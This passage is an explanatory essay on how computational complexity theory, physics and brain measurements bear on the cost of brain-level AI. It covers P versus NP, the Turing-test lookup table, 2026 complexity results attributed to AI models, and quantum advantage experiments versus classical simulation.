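# Computational complexity and the cost of brain-level AI: what theory, physics and brain measurements can tell a forecaster

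## What is the difference between being computable and being affordable?

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow as the problem gets bigger. It took shape in the 1960s, when computers became common enough for people to notice that many problems were infeasible to solve in practice even with a correct method. The theory bears on forecasts of brain-level AI, meaning a machine that can do the cognitive tasks a human can do, about as well, by whatever internal means. Nearly everyone who makes such forecasts grants that a computer could in principle do what a brain does, but they disagree about how much computation it would take. Some critics hold that results in complexity theory put the required amount out of reach, while other writers try to estimate that amount from biology, for example from the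 number of operations a brain performs each second.

Here, "in principle" means computable by a Turing machine, an imaginary device that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936 and the American logician Alonzo Church soon named. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite list of rules. Each rule uses the symbol under the head and the machine's internal state to determine what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that such a machine can compute anything a person could work out with pencil and paper by following exact instructions, without any insight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) stresses that this is a claim about human clerks. Whether a Turing machine can also simulate every physical system, including brains,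 is a separate question whose answer depends on the laws of physics.

A problem is computable if some step-by-step procedure solves it and always finishes, however long that takes. A computable problem can therefore still take too long to solve in practice. In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about the problem of deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. This is computable, since a machine can write out every string of that length and check each one. If there are two symbols to choose from, there are 2ⁿ strings. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson remarks in his 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that, for n = 1,000, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer checks them all.

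### How costs grow

Complexity theorists count the steps a computation takes as a function of n, the size of the input, such as the number of digits in a number or addresses on a delivery route. Under polynomial growth, the number of steps rises no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Under exponential growth, each increase of one in n multiplies the number of steps by a fixed factor. The table gives running times on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly the speed of a very large supercomputer.

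| Steps required | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 10⁻¹⁶ seconds | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds | 10⁻¹⁴ seconds |
| n³ | 10⁻¹⁵ seconds | 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ seconds | 10⁻¹² seconds |
| 2ⁿ | 10⁻¹⁵ seconds | 0.001 seconds | 40,000 years |

At n = 200, the last row would reach more than 10²⁴ times the age of the universe, which is about 4.5 × 10²⁰ milliseconds (Christopher Mole, *Computational Complexity*, 2025). A machine a thousand times faster could handle inputs ten times as large if the running time grows as n³, but it could only add about ten to n if the running time grows as 2ⁿ.

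Theorists sort problems into classes by such growth rates. The class P contains the problems that some procedure solves in polynomial time on every input, which theorists call tractable. Long multiplication is in P because the method taught at school takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a procedure can check in polynomial time, whether or not there is a fast way to find them. A Sudoku grid, for example, may take hours to fill in but a minute to check. Every problem in P is also in NP. Almost all complexity theorists assume that some problems in NP are not in P, though nobody has proved it.

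A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for all the others. Finding the shortest delivery round through a list of addresses is NP-hard. Theorists establish such facts by translation: they give a quick recipe that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. In Mole's example, a tractable method for telling whether a traveller can visit every station on a subway network exactly once would also tell a mapmaker whether three colours are enough for any given map. (Problems that are NP-hard and also lie in NP themselves go by the name NP-complete.)

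Counting solutions can be harder than finding one. A manager who knows which workers can do which jobs can find a complete assignment in polynomial time, if one exists, but nobody knows a polynomial-time way to count the complete assignments. This counting problem is among the hardest in #P (pronounced "sharp P"), the class of problems where the task is to count the solutions to a problem in NP.

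BQP is the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Such a computer works on superpositions of 0s and 1s instead of definite values. One example is splitting a large number into its prime factors, a problem whose difficulty protects much of the Internet's encryption. For a number of n digits, the best method known for ordinary computers takes roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, by Aaronson's estimate, while the mathematician Peter Shor's quantum algorithm takes about n³. Quantum computers don't speed up every problem this much, however. Nobody has found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for any NP-complete problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computational Complexity Theory*.

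### From a theorem to a bill

Proving that a problem is NP-hard does not by itself show that solving it in practice would take too much computation, for three reasons that each matter for arguments about the brain.

Theorems of this kind describe growth and ignore constant factors. A procedure that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × n steps runs in polynomial time, yet no one could run it even for n = 1. Conversely, a procedure that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps counts as exponential, but needs only two steps for an input of size one million. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives both formulas as caveats to the usual practice of equating "polynomial" with "feasible". Aaronson defends the practice on empirical grounds, because polynomial-time methods have turned out to be usable, and exponential ones unusable, often enough that theorists grew comfortable with the shorthand. That is a fair defence for someone designing software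 for inputs of every size. But human brains are all roughly the same size, and a forecaster needs to know how many steps a computation takes at that size, which a growth rate doesn't show.

The usual theorems also concern the worst case, meaning the resources needed for the hardest input of each size. Mole illustrates this with the video game Tetris. Computer scientists have proved that working out how many lines a given sequence of blocks can clear is NP-hard. Their proof encodes difficult logic problems as sequences of blocks, so those sequences are hard by design. It doesn't show how hard it is to play well on the random sequences that players actually meet. Satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true, is also NP-hard, yet programs solve many large practical instances quickly.

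Average-case complexity, the computation a problem typically requires under a stated distribution of inputs, would tell us more about minds than worst-case complexity. But theorems about it are much harder to prove, and they require specifying a distribution, while nobody knows the distribution of problems people face in ordinary life. We also can't assume that the typical case is always easy, because cryptographers look for problems that are hard on nearly every instance.

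Some problems that are intractable to solve exactly are easy to solve approximately. Suppose a town wants a camera on at least one end of every street, using as few cameras as possible. Finding the minimum is NP-hard, but a simple rule never uses more than twice the minimum: pick any street that has no camera yet, put one at each end, and repeat until every street has one. The streets picked this way share no corners, so even the best plan needs a separate camera for each of them. Other problems are hard even to approximate (the Tetris result covers approximate answers too). But people rarely solve NP-hard problems perfectly, and a proof that perfect answers are intractable does not show how much computation good enough answers need.

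### The lookup table

In 1950 Turing proposed a test for machine intelligence in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether the partner is a person or a program. Aaronson shows that computability theory cannot rule out a program that passes the test, using a simple argument that several philosophers and computer scientists had made earlier in another context.

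People decide whether they are dealing with another mind after exchanging a finite amount of information. Aaronson allows a very generous 10²⁰ bits, and only finitely many conversations fit within that limit. A table could list all of them, including every unfinished one, with the reply a particular person would give at that point. A program could then pass for that person without any intelligence, by looking up the conversation so far and printing the reply. Any finite table is computable, so such a program exists in the mathematical sense, and an objector who calls it impossible without mentioning resources is mistaken.

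The table would be far too large to build. Five minutes of chat at ordinary typing speed is about 1,000 characters. With 32 symbols available (the letters, a space and a little punctuation), there are 32¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of that length, or about 10¹⁵⁰⁵. Most of them are gibberish. If plausible English carries about one bit of information per character, a common rough estimate, then about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, or 10³⁰¹, are plausible. Aaronson cites a cosmological limit of roughly 10¹²² bits for any observable process. The full table, including gibberish, passes that limit at around 81 characters, the length of a single sentence, and every further character makes it 32 times larger.

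A sceptic can still claim that passing the test would take too many computing resources. Aaronson formulates this as a speculation that any program that passes must be about as wasteful as the table, with a running time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If that were true, no computer in the observable universe could imitate a person. One might object that growth rates are irrelevant because human conversations have a maximum length. Aaronson partly agrees. He doubts that the test makes sense for conversations of arbitrary length, but to whatever extent it does, he thinks the growth rate is the right thing to ask about.

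In 2011 he saw no compelling evidence for the speculation and little hope of proving it, since mathematicians cannot yet prove even P ≠ NP. Brains and chatbots provide some evidence against it. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses and manages conversation without an astronomically large table, so the sceptic must also claim that the brain does something an ordinary computer cannot copy efficiently. Chatbots now hold long conversations using programs that fit on a few disks. That doesn't refute the speculation for every possible judge and every length of conversation, but it makes the table look like a very poor guide to the computing resources conversation needs.

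The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson a variant that is harder to dismiss. A compact program for imitating a brain may exist, but finding it would take exponential resources. A computer could then run the program with modest computing resources, but nobody would ever manage to write it.

Some objections to machine intelligence do rest on computability. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a machine reasoning by fixed formal rules can never establish that its own rules are consistent, whereas human mathematicians can see that they are. Critics replied that a machine's rules don't have to be provably free of error, and that mathematicians have themselves been wrong about consistency, as Gottlob Frege was. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use a similar self-referential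 argument to prove something narrower. They consider a system that may answer or abstain, and call it accurate if it never answers wrongly and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. They then construct a program that runs the system on the program's own code, loops forever if the output is "this halts", and otherwise stops at once. An accurate system can never output "this halts", so the program does halt, and anyone who trusts the system can prove this in a few lines, while the system itself has to abstain. The proof is correct, but it concerns an input built to cause trouble, as Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge, and it doesn't apply to a machine that is sometimes confidently wrong, as people are. Neither argument gives a reason to think that brain-level AI would be expensive.

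### Simulating physics, and counting operations

The extended Church-Turing thesis does connect physics with computing time. It is the claim that an ordinary computer with access to random bits can simulate any physical computing process with at most polynomial slowdown. The computer scientist Andrew Yao gave a version without the random bits in 2003: if some device computes a function in time T(n), then a Turing machine can compute it in time T(n)ᵏ, for some fixed k that depends on the problem. Logic alone cannot establish the thesis. It would be in doubt if, to use Aaronson's example, soap bubbles could solve hard optimisation problems faster than the fastest computers. *Remarks on the Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, his 2014 slides, reports that many researchers already think the thesis is false because of quantum computing, and that a version with a quantum computer as the simulator has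 no known counterexample.

If the thesis holds for whatever the brain does, simulating a brain can't require exponentially more steps than the brain itself takes. But a polynomial increase can still make the simulation impractical, depending on the constant and the exponent. If, for illustration, a second of brain activity amounts to 10¹⁵ steps and k = 2, the simulation could take 10³⁰ steps, or about 30,000 years on the machine in the table above. The only way to find out whether a simulation is practical is to estimate the actual number of operations.

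People who make such estimates count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real-valued numbers, such as an addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. Running compute is the FLOP/s that a finished system needs in order to act, and training compute is the total FLOP used to produce it. The first is a rate and the second a total, so they are not directly comparable. For example, a computer that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a year performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP. In Kalai's scenario, the running compute is modest but the training compute is more than anyone could supply. FLOP counts also leave out memory. The lookup table fails because it needs too much storage, even though finding one entry in a well-organised table takes very few operations.

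## How much of the hardness is proved, and how much is assumed?

An argument that some mental ability is intractable usually combines a theorem that the task is NP-hard with the assumption that P ≠ NP, which implies that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow explained that his field relies on such assumptions because it lacks the tools to prove strong lower bounds. A lower bound is a proof that every possible method needs at least a certain number of steps. Theorists do have strong lower bounds for some problems. For example, they have proved that finding the winner from a given position takes exponential time in a form of chess played on boards of any size. But most arguments about minds use problems for which nobody has such a proof.

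### P versus NP

Inferring that a problem is intractable because it is NP-hard assumes that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a polynomial-time method exists for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Such methods could find a formal proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one, and could break the codes that protect the Internet. But their running times might have such large exponents that nobody could run them.

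If P ≠ NP, no method solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time on every input. Typical inputs could still be easy, and even on the hardest inputs the running time could grow fairly slowly. For example, a method that takes n^(log n) steps is not polynomial, because its exponent keeps rising, but for n = 100 it needs only about 2 × 10¹³ steps (logarithms are to base 2 throughout this section). The supercomputer in the earlier table would finish these in 0.00002 seconds, whereas 2ⁿ steps would take it 40,000 years.

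Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP. Bill Gasarch gave his reasons for believing it in an old draft that he published in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One is that many people have looked for a polynomial-time method for satisfiability without finding one. He gives more weight to another, that such a method would solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. He regards neither as a proof.

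Fortnow writes in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026) that he doesn't expect people, machines or both together to prove that P ≠ NP in his lifetime. A proof would have to rule out every polynomial-time method, including those with no visible connection to the problem. He borrows an example from Gasarch about cliques, which are groups of points in a network that are all linked to one another. A computer can store the network as a matrix of 0s and 1s and calculate the matrix's eigenvalues, a list of numbers that reflect its structure. A method might then report a large clique whenever the gap between two eigenvalues in prime-numbered positions is a certain size. This method doesn't work, but a proof must exclude it along with infinitely many others.

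A reader objected in the comments that Turing also ruled out infinitely many programs when he proved that none can decide whether any given program halts, and his proof is short. Turing's technique, diagonalization, takes a supposed solution and builds a program that runs it and then does the opposite. This alone cannot settle P versus NP, because such an argument would work just as well if every computer could consult an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers certain questions in one step. P = NP with some oracles and P ≠ NP with others, so an argument that works for all oracles can't decide between them. As of June, nobody could even prove that satisfiability takes more than quadratic time, a problem that Fortnow thinks should be "galactically simpler".

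AI systems have since proved many results, but not P ≠ NP. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. Aaronson, in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, observed that P ≠ NP was missing from the list, "surely not for lack of trying". In November Fortnow wrote that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, though he still thought P versus NP needed techniques that AI wouldn't find on its own.

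### The determinant and the permanent

Since the late 1970s, theorists have treated the conjecture VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP by one of its models on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released another later the same day, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

The conjecture, due to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, concerns two ways of turning a square matrix into a single number. If the rows are (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, take one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them together, and do this in every possible way. The permanent is the sum of all these products. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of them. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works through the matrix with rows (1,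 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9):

- determinant: 1 × (45 − 48) − 2 × (36 − 42) + 3 × (32 − 35) = 0
- permanent: 1 × (45 + 48) + 2 × (36 + 42) + 3 × (32 + 35) = 450

A 20 × 20 matrix has more than 10¹⁸ such products. The determinant has a shortcut, because adding a multiple of one row to another leaves it unchanged. A computer can use this to turn every entry below the diagonal into zero and then multiply the diagonal entries together, which takes about n³ steps in all. The same row operation can change the permanent, and the best known method for computing the permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps. If a matrix has a 1 where a worker can do a job and a 0 where they can't, its permanent counts the ways the manager can give every worker a different job.

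Valiant asked how many additions and multiplications the permanent requires. An algebraic circuit is a list of such operations that starts from the matrix entries and fixed constants. Each operation can use any earlier result, so x⁸ takes only three multiplications, which produce x², x⁴ and then x⁸. VP contains the polynomials, such as the determinant, that have circuits of polynomial size. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of a polynomial in VP, and Valiant showed that the permanent is as hard as anything in that class. VP ≠ VNP therefore means the permanent has no circuits of polynomial size.

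Anthropic's model proved that the permanent of an n × n matrix needs circuits of size 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), where Ω stands for "at least some fixed multiple of". A polynomial nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), which has only the first power of log n in the exponent, so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, though only at large n. If the fixed multiple were 1, the bound would be only about 3 million operations for n = 1,000, and it would not pass n³ until n reached 2²⁷, about 134 million. OpenAI's bound is slightly lower, with a power of 5/4 in place of 4/3.

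In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow calls this the most important result in complexity theory so far this year and explains why it leaves P versus NP open. Algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary programs, which can inspect a number's individual binary digits and choose the next step accordingly. A fast program for the permanent could therefore exist even though a small algebraic circuit for it does not. Similar questions can also be much harder in one setting than in the other. Satisfiability is NP-complete, but deciding whether a small algebraic circuit computes anything other than the zero polynomial is easy with random inputs, because a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere will rarely evaluate to zero on them. Even a version of VP ≠ VNP for circuits that work on bits would be weaker than the statement that NP problems need circuits of more than polynomial size. Fortnow considers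 P versus NP still "far out of reach for man or machine".

The theorem puts no price on cognition either. It concerns the exact value of one polynomial, for matrices of unlimited size, on a device that can only add and multiply. Nobody has shown that people need exact permanents to hold a conversation or plan a day, and randomised methods can approximate the permanent of any matrix without negative entries in polynomial time. (Exact permanents do matter in some experiments with photons, where they determine the probabilities of the outcomes.)

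### The exponential time hypothesis

Because P ≠ NP leaves the growth rate open, theorists adopted stronger assumptions to get definite running times. The best known concerns 3-SAT, a standard form of satisfiability. The problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three variables to have a stated value. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), under which every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. A strong version (SETH) covers conditions with k variables each. Under SETH, for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no method solves the problem in 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

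Theorists have derived many other lower bounds from the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) and its strong form (SETH). For example, if ETH is true, no algorithm can find a clique of k points in a network of n points much faster than by trying every group of k. Fortnow wrote in 2016 that nobody could be completely confident SETH was true, but that it was unlikely to be disproved soon.

Both hypotheses are false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a method, found by one of its models, that solves satisfiability for any fixed k and even counts the solutions. Fortnow gives the running time in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For n variables and m conditions it is

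(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)),

where O stands for "at most some fixed multiple of". The first factor is a polynomial. The exponent of the second is n times a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below cn for every c, however small. This refutes ETH, and SETH with it, because SETH implies ETH. A model at Anthropic had independently found a similar method on 16 October with no human input, according to Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

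The shrinking is extremely slow. If the fixed multiple were 1, the new method would save nothing at n = 65,536, and the exponent would not fall to half of n until there were about 10⁷⁷ variables. The actual constants are much worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculates from OpenAI's own parameters that the method tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, which includes every input that fits in the memory of any computer. Fortnow predicts that no version of the method will ever beat the solvers already in use.

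The method also doesn't improve on the best known algorithms for many other NP problems. For the travelling salesman problem, the general form of the delivery round, those algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. Translating the problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears. According to Fortnow, a comparable speed-up for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where the exponent of n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the new result is far from that.

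Two related conjectures had been disproved three weeks earlier. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and a well-known method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps by the standard method. Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022) still listed SETH alongside the conjectures that no method for these two problems could have a smaller exponent. Some theorists had assumed only that at least one of the three was true, since researchers in three separate fields were unlikely to have all missed a faster method. But an Anthropic model found methods that take n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP with whole-number distances, and Vassilevska Williams wrote them up with Josh Alman. Ignoring constant factors, the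 new 3SUM method saves less than 2% of the steps on a list of a billion numbers.

The unique games conjecture turned out to be true. It is about equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. Even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies 1% is NP-hard. Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (2026) that a proof was among the manuscripts OpenAI released on 6 October. The result implies that even good approximations are NP-hard for many optimisation problems, though calling them intractable still requires assuming P ≠ NP.

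These results should lower confidence in assumptions about exact growth rates, which rested largely on decades of failed attempts to find faster methods. They also slightly weaken the case for P ≠ NP, which relies partly on failed attempts too. But P ≠ NP still looks very likely, because a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give fast methods for everything in NP, whereas Gasarch counted only 15 to 20 problems whose difficulty is tied to that of 3SUM. The new method for 3-SAT is also far from polynomial time.

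Anyone who argues that a mental task is intractable therefore needs to say which assumption they use. An argument that the task takes exponential time because ETH is true now rests on a refuted premise, although the task may still take exponential time for other reasons. The refutation hasn't reduced the computation that any mental task requires. It lowered the growth rate for 3-SAT, but not the time needed to solve any formula small enough for a computer to store.

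Some arguments require typical cases to be hard, which would not follow even from P ≠ NP. They take their assumptions from cryptography, and those assumptions are also being challenged. In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) wrote on 27 November that AI companies would soon release a major theoretical advance in codebreaking. He said the advance would not endanger any system in use, but that it would be astonishing luck if every current protocol survived the new AI mathematicians.

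| Assumption | Status in early December 2026 | Arguments about minds that use it |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Open | A mental task, such as planning or learning from behaviour, is intractable because it is NP-hard |
| VP ≠ VNP | Proved | None directly |
| ETH and SETH | Refuted | An NP-hard mental task takes exponential time |
| 3SUM and APSP conjectures | Refuted | Few; they would set a minimum exponent for tasks that are already tractable |
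| Unique games conjecture | Proved | Even approximate answers are intractable (if P ≠ NP) |
| Hardness of typical cases, as in cryptography | Open | Some patterns are too expensive to learn from examples |

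## Have quantum computers shown that ordinary computers cannot simulate nature cheaply?

The extended Church-Turing thesis is partly a claim about physics, so experiments can count against it, unlike P ≠ NP. Quantum computers provide the main evidence against it. Since 2019, several companies and universities have announced a quantum advantage, meaning that a quantum device did a task that no classical (non-quantum) computer could do in a feasible time. Earlier papers called this quantum supremacy. Other researchers have since reproduced the output of many of these devices on classical computers, which is known as classical simulation. This has refuted some of the claims, while others still stand.

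### Why quantum mechanics threatens the thesis

Measuring a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, gives either 0 or 1. Each possible result has an amplitude, a complex number whose squared size is the probability of that result. A group of n qubits has 2ⁿ possible results and so 2ⁿ amplitudes. For 53 qubits that is about 9 × 10¹⁵ amplitudes, which fill 72 petabytes at eight bytes each, and each additional qubit doubles the total.

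The number of amplitudes doesn't by itself make a quantum computer hard to simulate. A hundred coin tosses also have 2¹⁰⁰ possible results, each with its own probability, and a computer can easily simulate them one toss at a time. But amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative, so when a quantum computer can reach the same result by several routes, the amplitudes of those routes may cancel when added. A simulation that follows one route at a time misses this cancellation.

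Classical computers can simulate some quantum circuits in polynomial time. A quantum circuit is a sequence of gates, which are operations on one or two qubits at a time. Circuits that use only gates from a set known as the Clifford gates are one example. These circuits can still entangle all their qubits, which means that describing each qubit separately does not capture the state of the whole.

Shor's factoring algorithm of 1994 gave a strong reason to think that no such shortcut exists in general. To factor 15, one can choose a smaller number, such as 7, and list the remainders after dividing its successive powers by 15: 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1. The list repeats every four steps, and raising 7 to half that number gives 7², or 49. The numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. The same method works for larger numbers, though it may take a few tries with different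 starting numbers, but for a number with hundreds of digits the list is far too long to write out. A quantum computer puts all the powers into superposition, and the amplitudes cancel except at values that reveal how often the list repeats.

So either there is an undiscovered fast classical method for factoring, or something in nature stops large quantum computers from working, or the extended thesis is false. The evidence against a fast classical method is mostly that people have tried and failed to find one, as it was for 3SUM until this autumn.

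### What exact classical sampling would imply

Another argument against the thesis relies on the polynomial hierarchy instead of on factoring. The hierarchy is a ladder of problem classes that starts with P and NP. An NP problem asks whether there is some x that passes a quick check. A problem one level up asks whether there is some x such that, for every y, the pair passes a quick check, as when a chess player looks for a move that is good against every reply. Each further level adds another "there is" or "for every". Theorists believe that every level contains problems that the levels below it don't. If any level added nothing new, the levels above it would add nothing either, which theorists call a collapse of the hierarchy. If P = NP, the whole hierarchy would collapse to P.

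Now suppose that a classical program could imitate any quantum circuit in polynomial time, producing each output with exactly the right probability.

1. The program turns random bits into outputs, so the probability of an output is the fraction of random strings that lead to it.
2. Estimating such a fraction to within 1% is a problem inside the third level of the hierarchy, as the computer scientist Larry Stockmeyer showed in the 1980s.
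3. The same probability is also the squared size of a sum of exponentially many amplitudes that partly cancel. For some circuits, estimating that sum is as hard as anything in #P, the class of counting problems.
4. Anyone who could solve #P problems could solve every problem in the hierarchy, by a theorem of Seinosuke Toda. The hierarchy would therefore collapse to its third level.

The quantum device itself does not gain the ability to solve counting problems. It produces samples, and a typical output of a 50-qubit circuit has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, so nobody could estimate that probability by waiting for the output to appear again.

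This argument covers only exact simulation. Real devices make errors, so a fair comparison allows the classical program some errors too. Around 2010 Aaronson and his student Alex Arkhipov designed an experiment called boson sampling with this difficulty in mind. An experimenter sends n identical photons into a network of half-silvered mirrors and records which detectors they reach. The probability of each pattern is the squared magnitude of the permanent of an n × n matrix that describes the network, because each product in the permanent is the amplitude for one way of matching photons to detectors. The matrix entries are complex numbers, so the products can cancel, and the randomised methods that approximate permanents of non-negative matrices don't help.

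Extending the hardness argument to approximate sampling takes two further assumptions about random matrices, which Meng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Permanent Anti-Concentration for Random Gaussian Matrices in Boson Sampling*, set out. One is that approximating the permanent is hard for typical matrices and not just for specially built ones. The other is the permanent anti-concentration conjecture. A program whose total error is small can still be off on any single pattern by a small fraction of the average probability. That makes for a useful estimate unless the true probability is far below average, and the conjecture rules this out for most patterns. If G is an n × n matrix of independent complex numbers drawn from a bell curve, the conjecture states that there is a polynomial p for which

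Pr( |per G| < √(n!) / p(n, 1/δ) ) < δ

for every n and every δ > 0. Here √(n!) is the typical size of the permanent, in the root-mean-square sense.

Koehler and Leung (2026) proved this conjecture in *Anticoncentration of the Permanent in Ginibre Ensembles*. The permanent's absolute value is below ε√(n!) with probability at most a constant times nε². If the constant were 1, a 50 × 50 matrix would have a permanent below a hundredth of its typical size at most 0.5% of the time. Their proof compares the permanent with the determinant, whose exact distribution is known because rotating such a random matrix doesn't change its probability distribution. They show that for any s ≥ 0, the average of e^(−s|per G|²) is at most the same average for the determinant. These averages are large when a quantity is often close to zero, so the comparison limits how often the permanent can be tiny. Aaronson writes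 in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that many earlier attempts to prove the conjecture had failed, including one by the mathematician Terence Tao.

Photon experiments mostly use a variant called Gaussian boson sampling, which replaces single photons with laser-generated pulses of "squeezed" light. *Local Anticoncentration for Gaussian Boson Sampling via Conditional Wishart Geometry* (2026) proves the corresponding bound for that variant. But the assumption that typical cases are hard remains unproved for both versions. The new proof that VP ≠ VNP doesn't establish it, because that theorem is about computing permanents exactly. The case for hardness is stronger than it was a year ago, but it still depends on conjectures.

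### Random circuit sampling

Google and others chose a different sampling task because it suits chips made of superconducting qubits. The experimenter sets every qubit to 0 and then runs a series of cycles. Each cycle applies a randomly chosen one-qubit gate to every qubit, then a two-qubit gate to pairs of neighbours. After the last cycle, the experimenter measures all n qubits and records a string of n bits. Running the same circuit a million times gives a million strings.

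A perfect device would not produce all strings equally often. The amplitudes reinforce each other for some strings and cancel for others, so the strings have very unequal probabilities. The usual score, linear cross-entropy, measures how strongly a set of samples favours the likelier strings:

score = 2ⁿ × (average of p(x) over the samples) − 1,

where p(x) is the probability that a perfect device would output the string x. Someone has to calculate each p(x) on a classical computer.

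Suppose a two-qubit circuit has four possible output strings with ideal probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. Random guessing picks each string equally often, so the average ideal probability p(x) of its picks is 1/4 and the score is 4 × 1/4 − 1 = 0. A perfect device gives an average of 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 3/8 and a score of 4 × 3/8 − 1 = 0.5. For large random circuits, a perfect device scores about 1, and the score falls to about 0.01 if errors turn 99% of the runs into random noise. Under suitable assumptions about the noise, the score therefore estimates the fidelity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how close the device came to the state it was supposed to produce.

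Anyone who can calculate p(x) can simulate the circuit, so nobody can calculate the score for a circuit that is too hard to simulate. In *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*, Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two common methods to infer the fidelity of the hard circuit from other circuits that are easier to check. They removed the gates that joined different regions of the chip, simulated each region separately and multiplied the scores. They also ran circuits forwards and then backwards, and counted how often the original string returned.

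A good score doesn't guarantee good samples either. Sedrakyan and colleagues calculate that a program could match their score of 0.00018 by cutting the circuit in half and simulating the halves separately, but its fidelity would be only about 10⁻⁸.

### Google's 10,000 years

In 2019 Google ran 20 cycles on 53 qubits of its Sycamore chip. The chip took 200 seconds to produce a million samples with a score of about 0.002, and Google estimated that the best classical method would need 10,000 years on a supercomputer.

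IBM objected within weeks, as Fortune (2019) reported. Its researchers calculated that the Summit supercomputer could perform the same task in about two and a half days by storing all 2⁵³ amplitudes on its hard disks. Google had assumed a method that used far less storage but took much longer. IBM never ran its version, so its figure was also an estimate.

The simulations that followed used tensor networks. A programmer writes each gate as a small table of numbers and records which tables share a qubit. Merging two tables means multiplying their entries and summing over the indices they share. After all the merges, the one remaining number is the amplitude of one output string. The tables can be merged in any order without changing the answer, but the order determines how large the intermediate tables become, and a bad choice can increase the computation required by many orders of magnitude.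 Finding the best order is an NP-hard problem, so programs search for a good one.

Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) recount in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* how Google's 10,000-year figure fell. Tensor networks cut the time to days on a small cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that also train AI systems. Later programs needed hours and then minutes. In 2024 a Chinese team used 1,432 GPUs to produce better samples than Sycamore's in less time than Sycamore had taken. The time had fallen from 10,000 years to under 200 seconds in five years, a factor of more than a billion, and faster chips explain only a small part of that reduction.

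### Photons and magnets

Chinese physicists claimed a quantum advantage with photons in 2020. Their machine, Jiuzhang, detected up to 76 photons in a network with 100 outputs, and they estimated that it produced samples about 10¹⁴ times faster than a supercomputer could. A successor reached 113 photons and 144 outputs. The main weakness of these machines was that they lost many photons on the way to the detectors. In 2024, Changhun Oh and colleagues published a tensor-network method that needs less computation as more photons are lost, because the loss removes much of the entanglement. They used it on GPUs to simulate the largest experiments up to that time, and their samples matched the predicted correlations between detectors more closely than the experiments' samples did. The Chinese group responded in 2025 with a machine that loses fewer photons and detects up to 3,050 of them.

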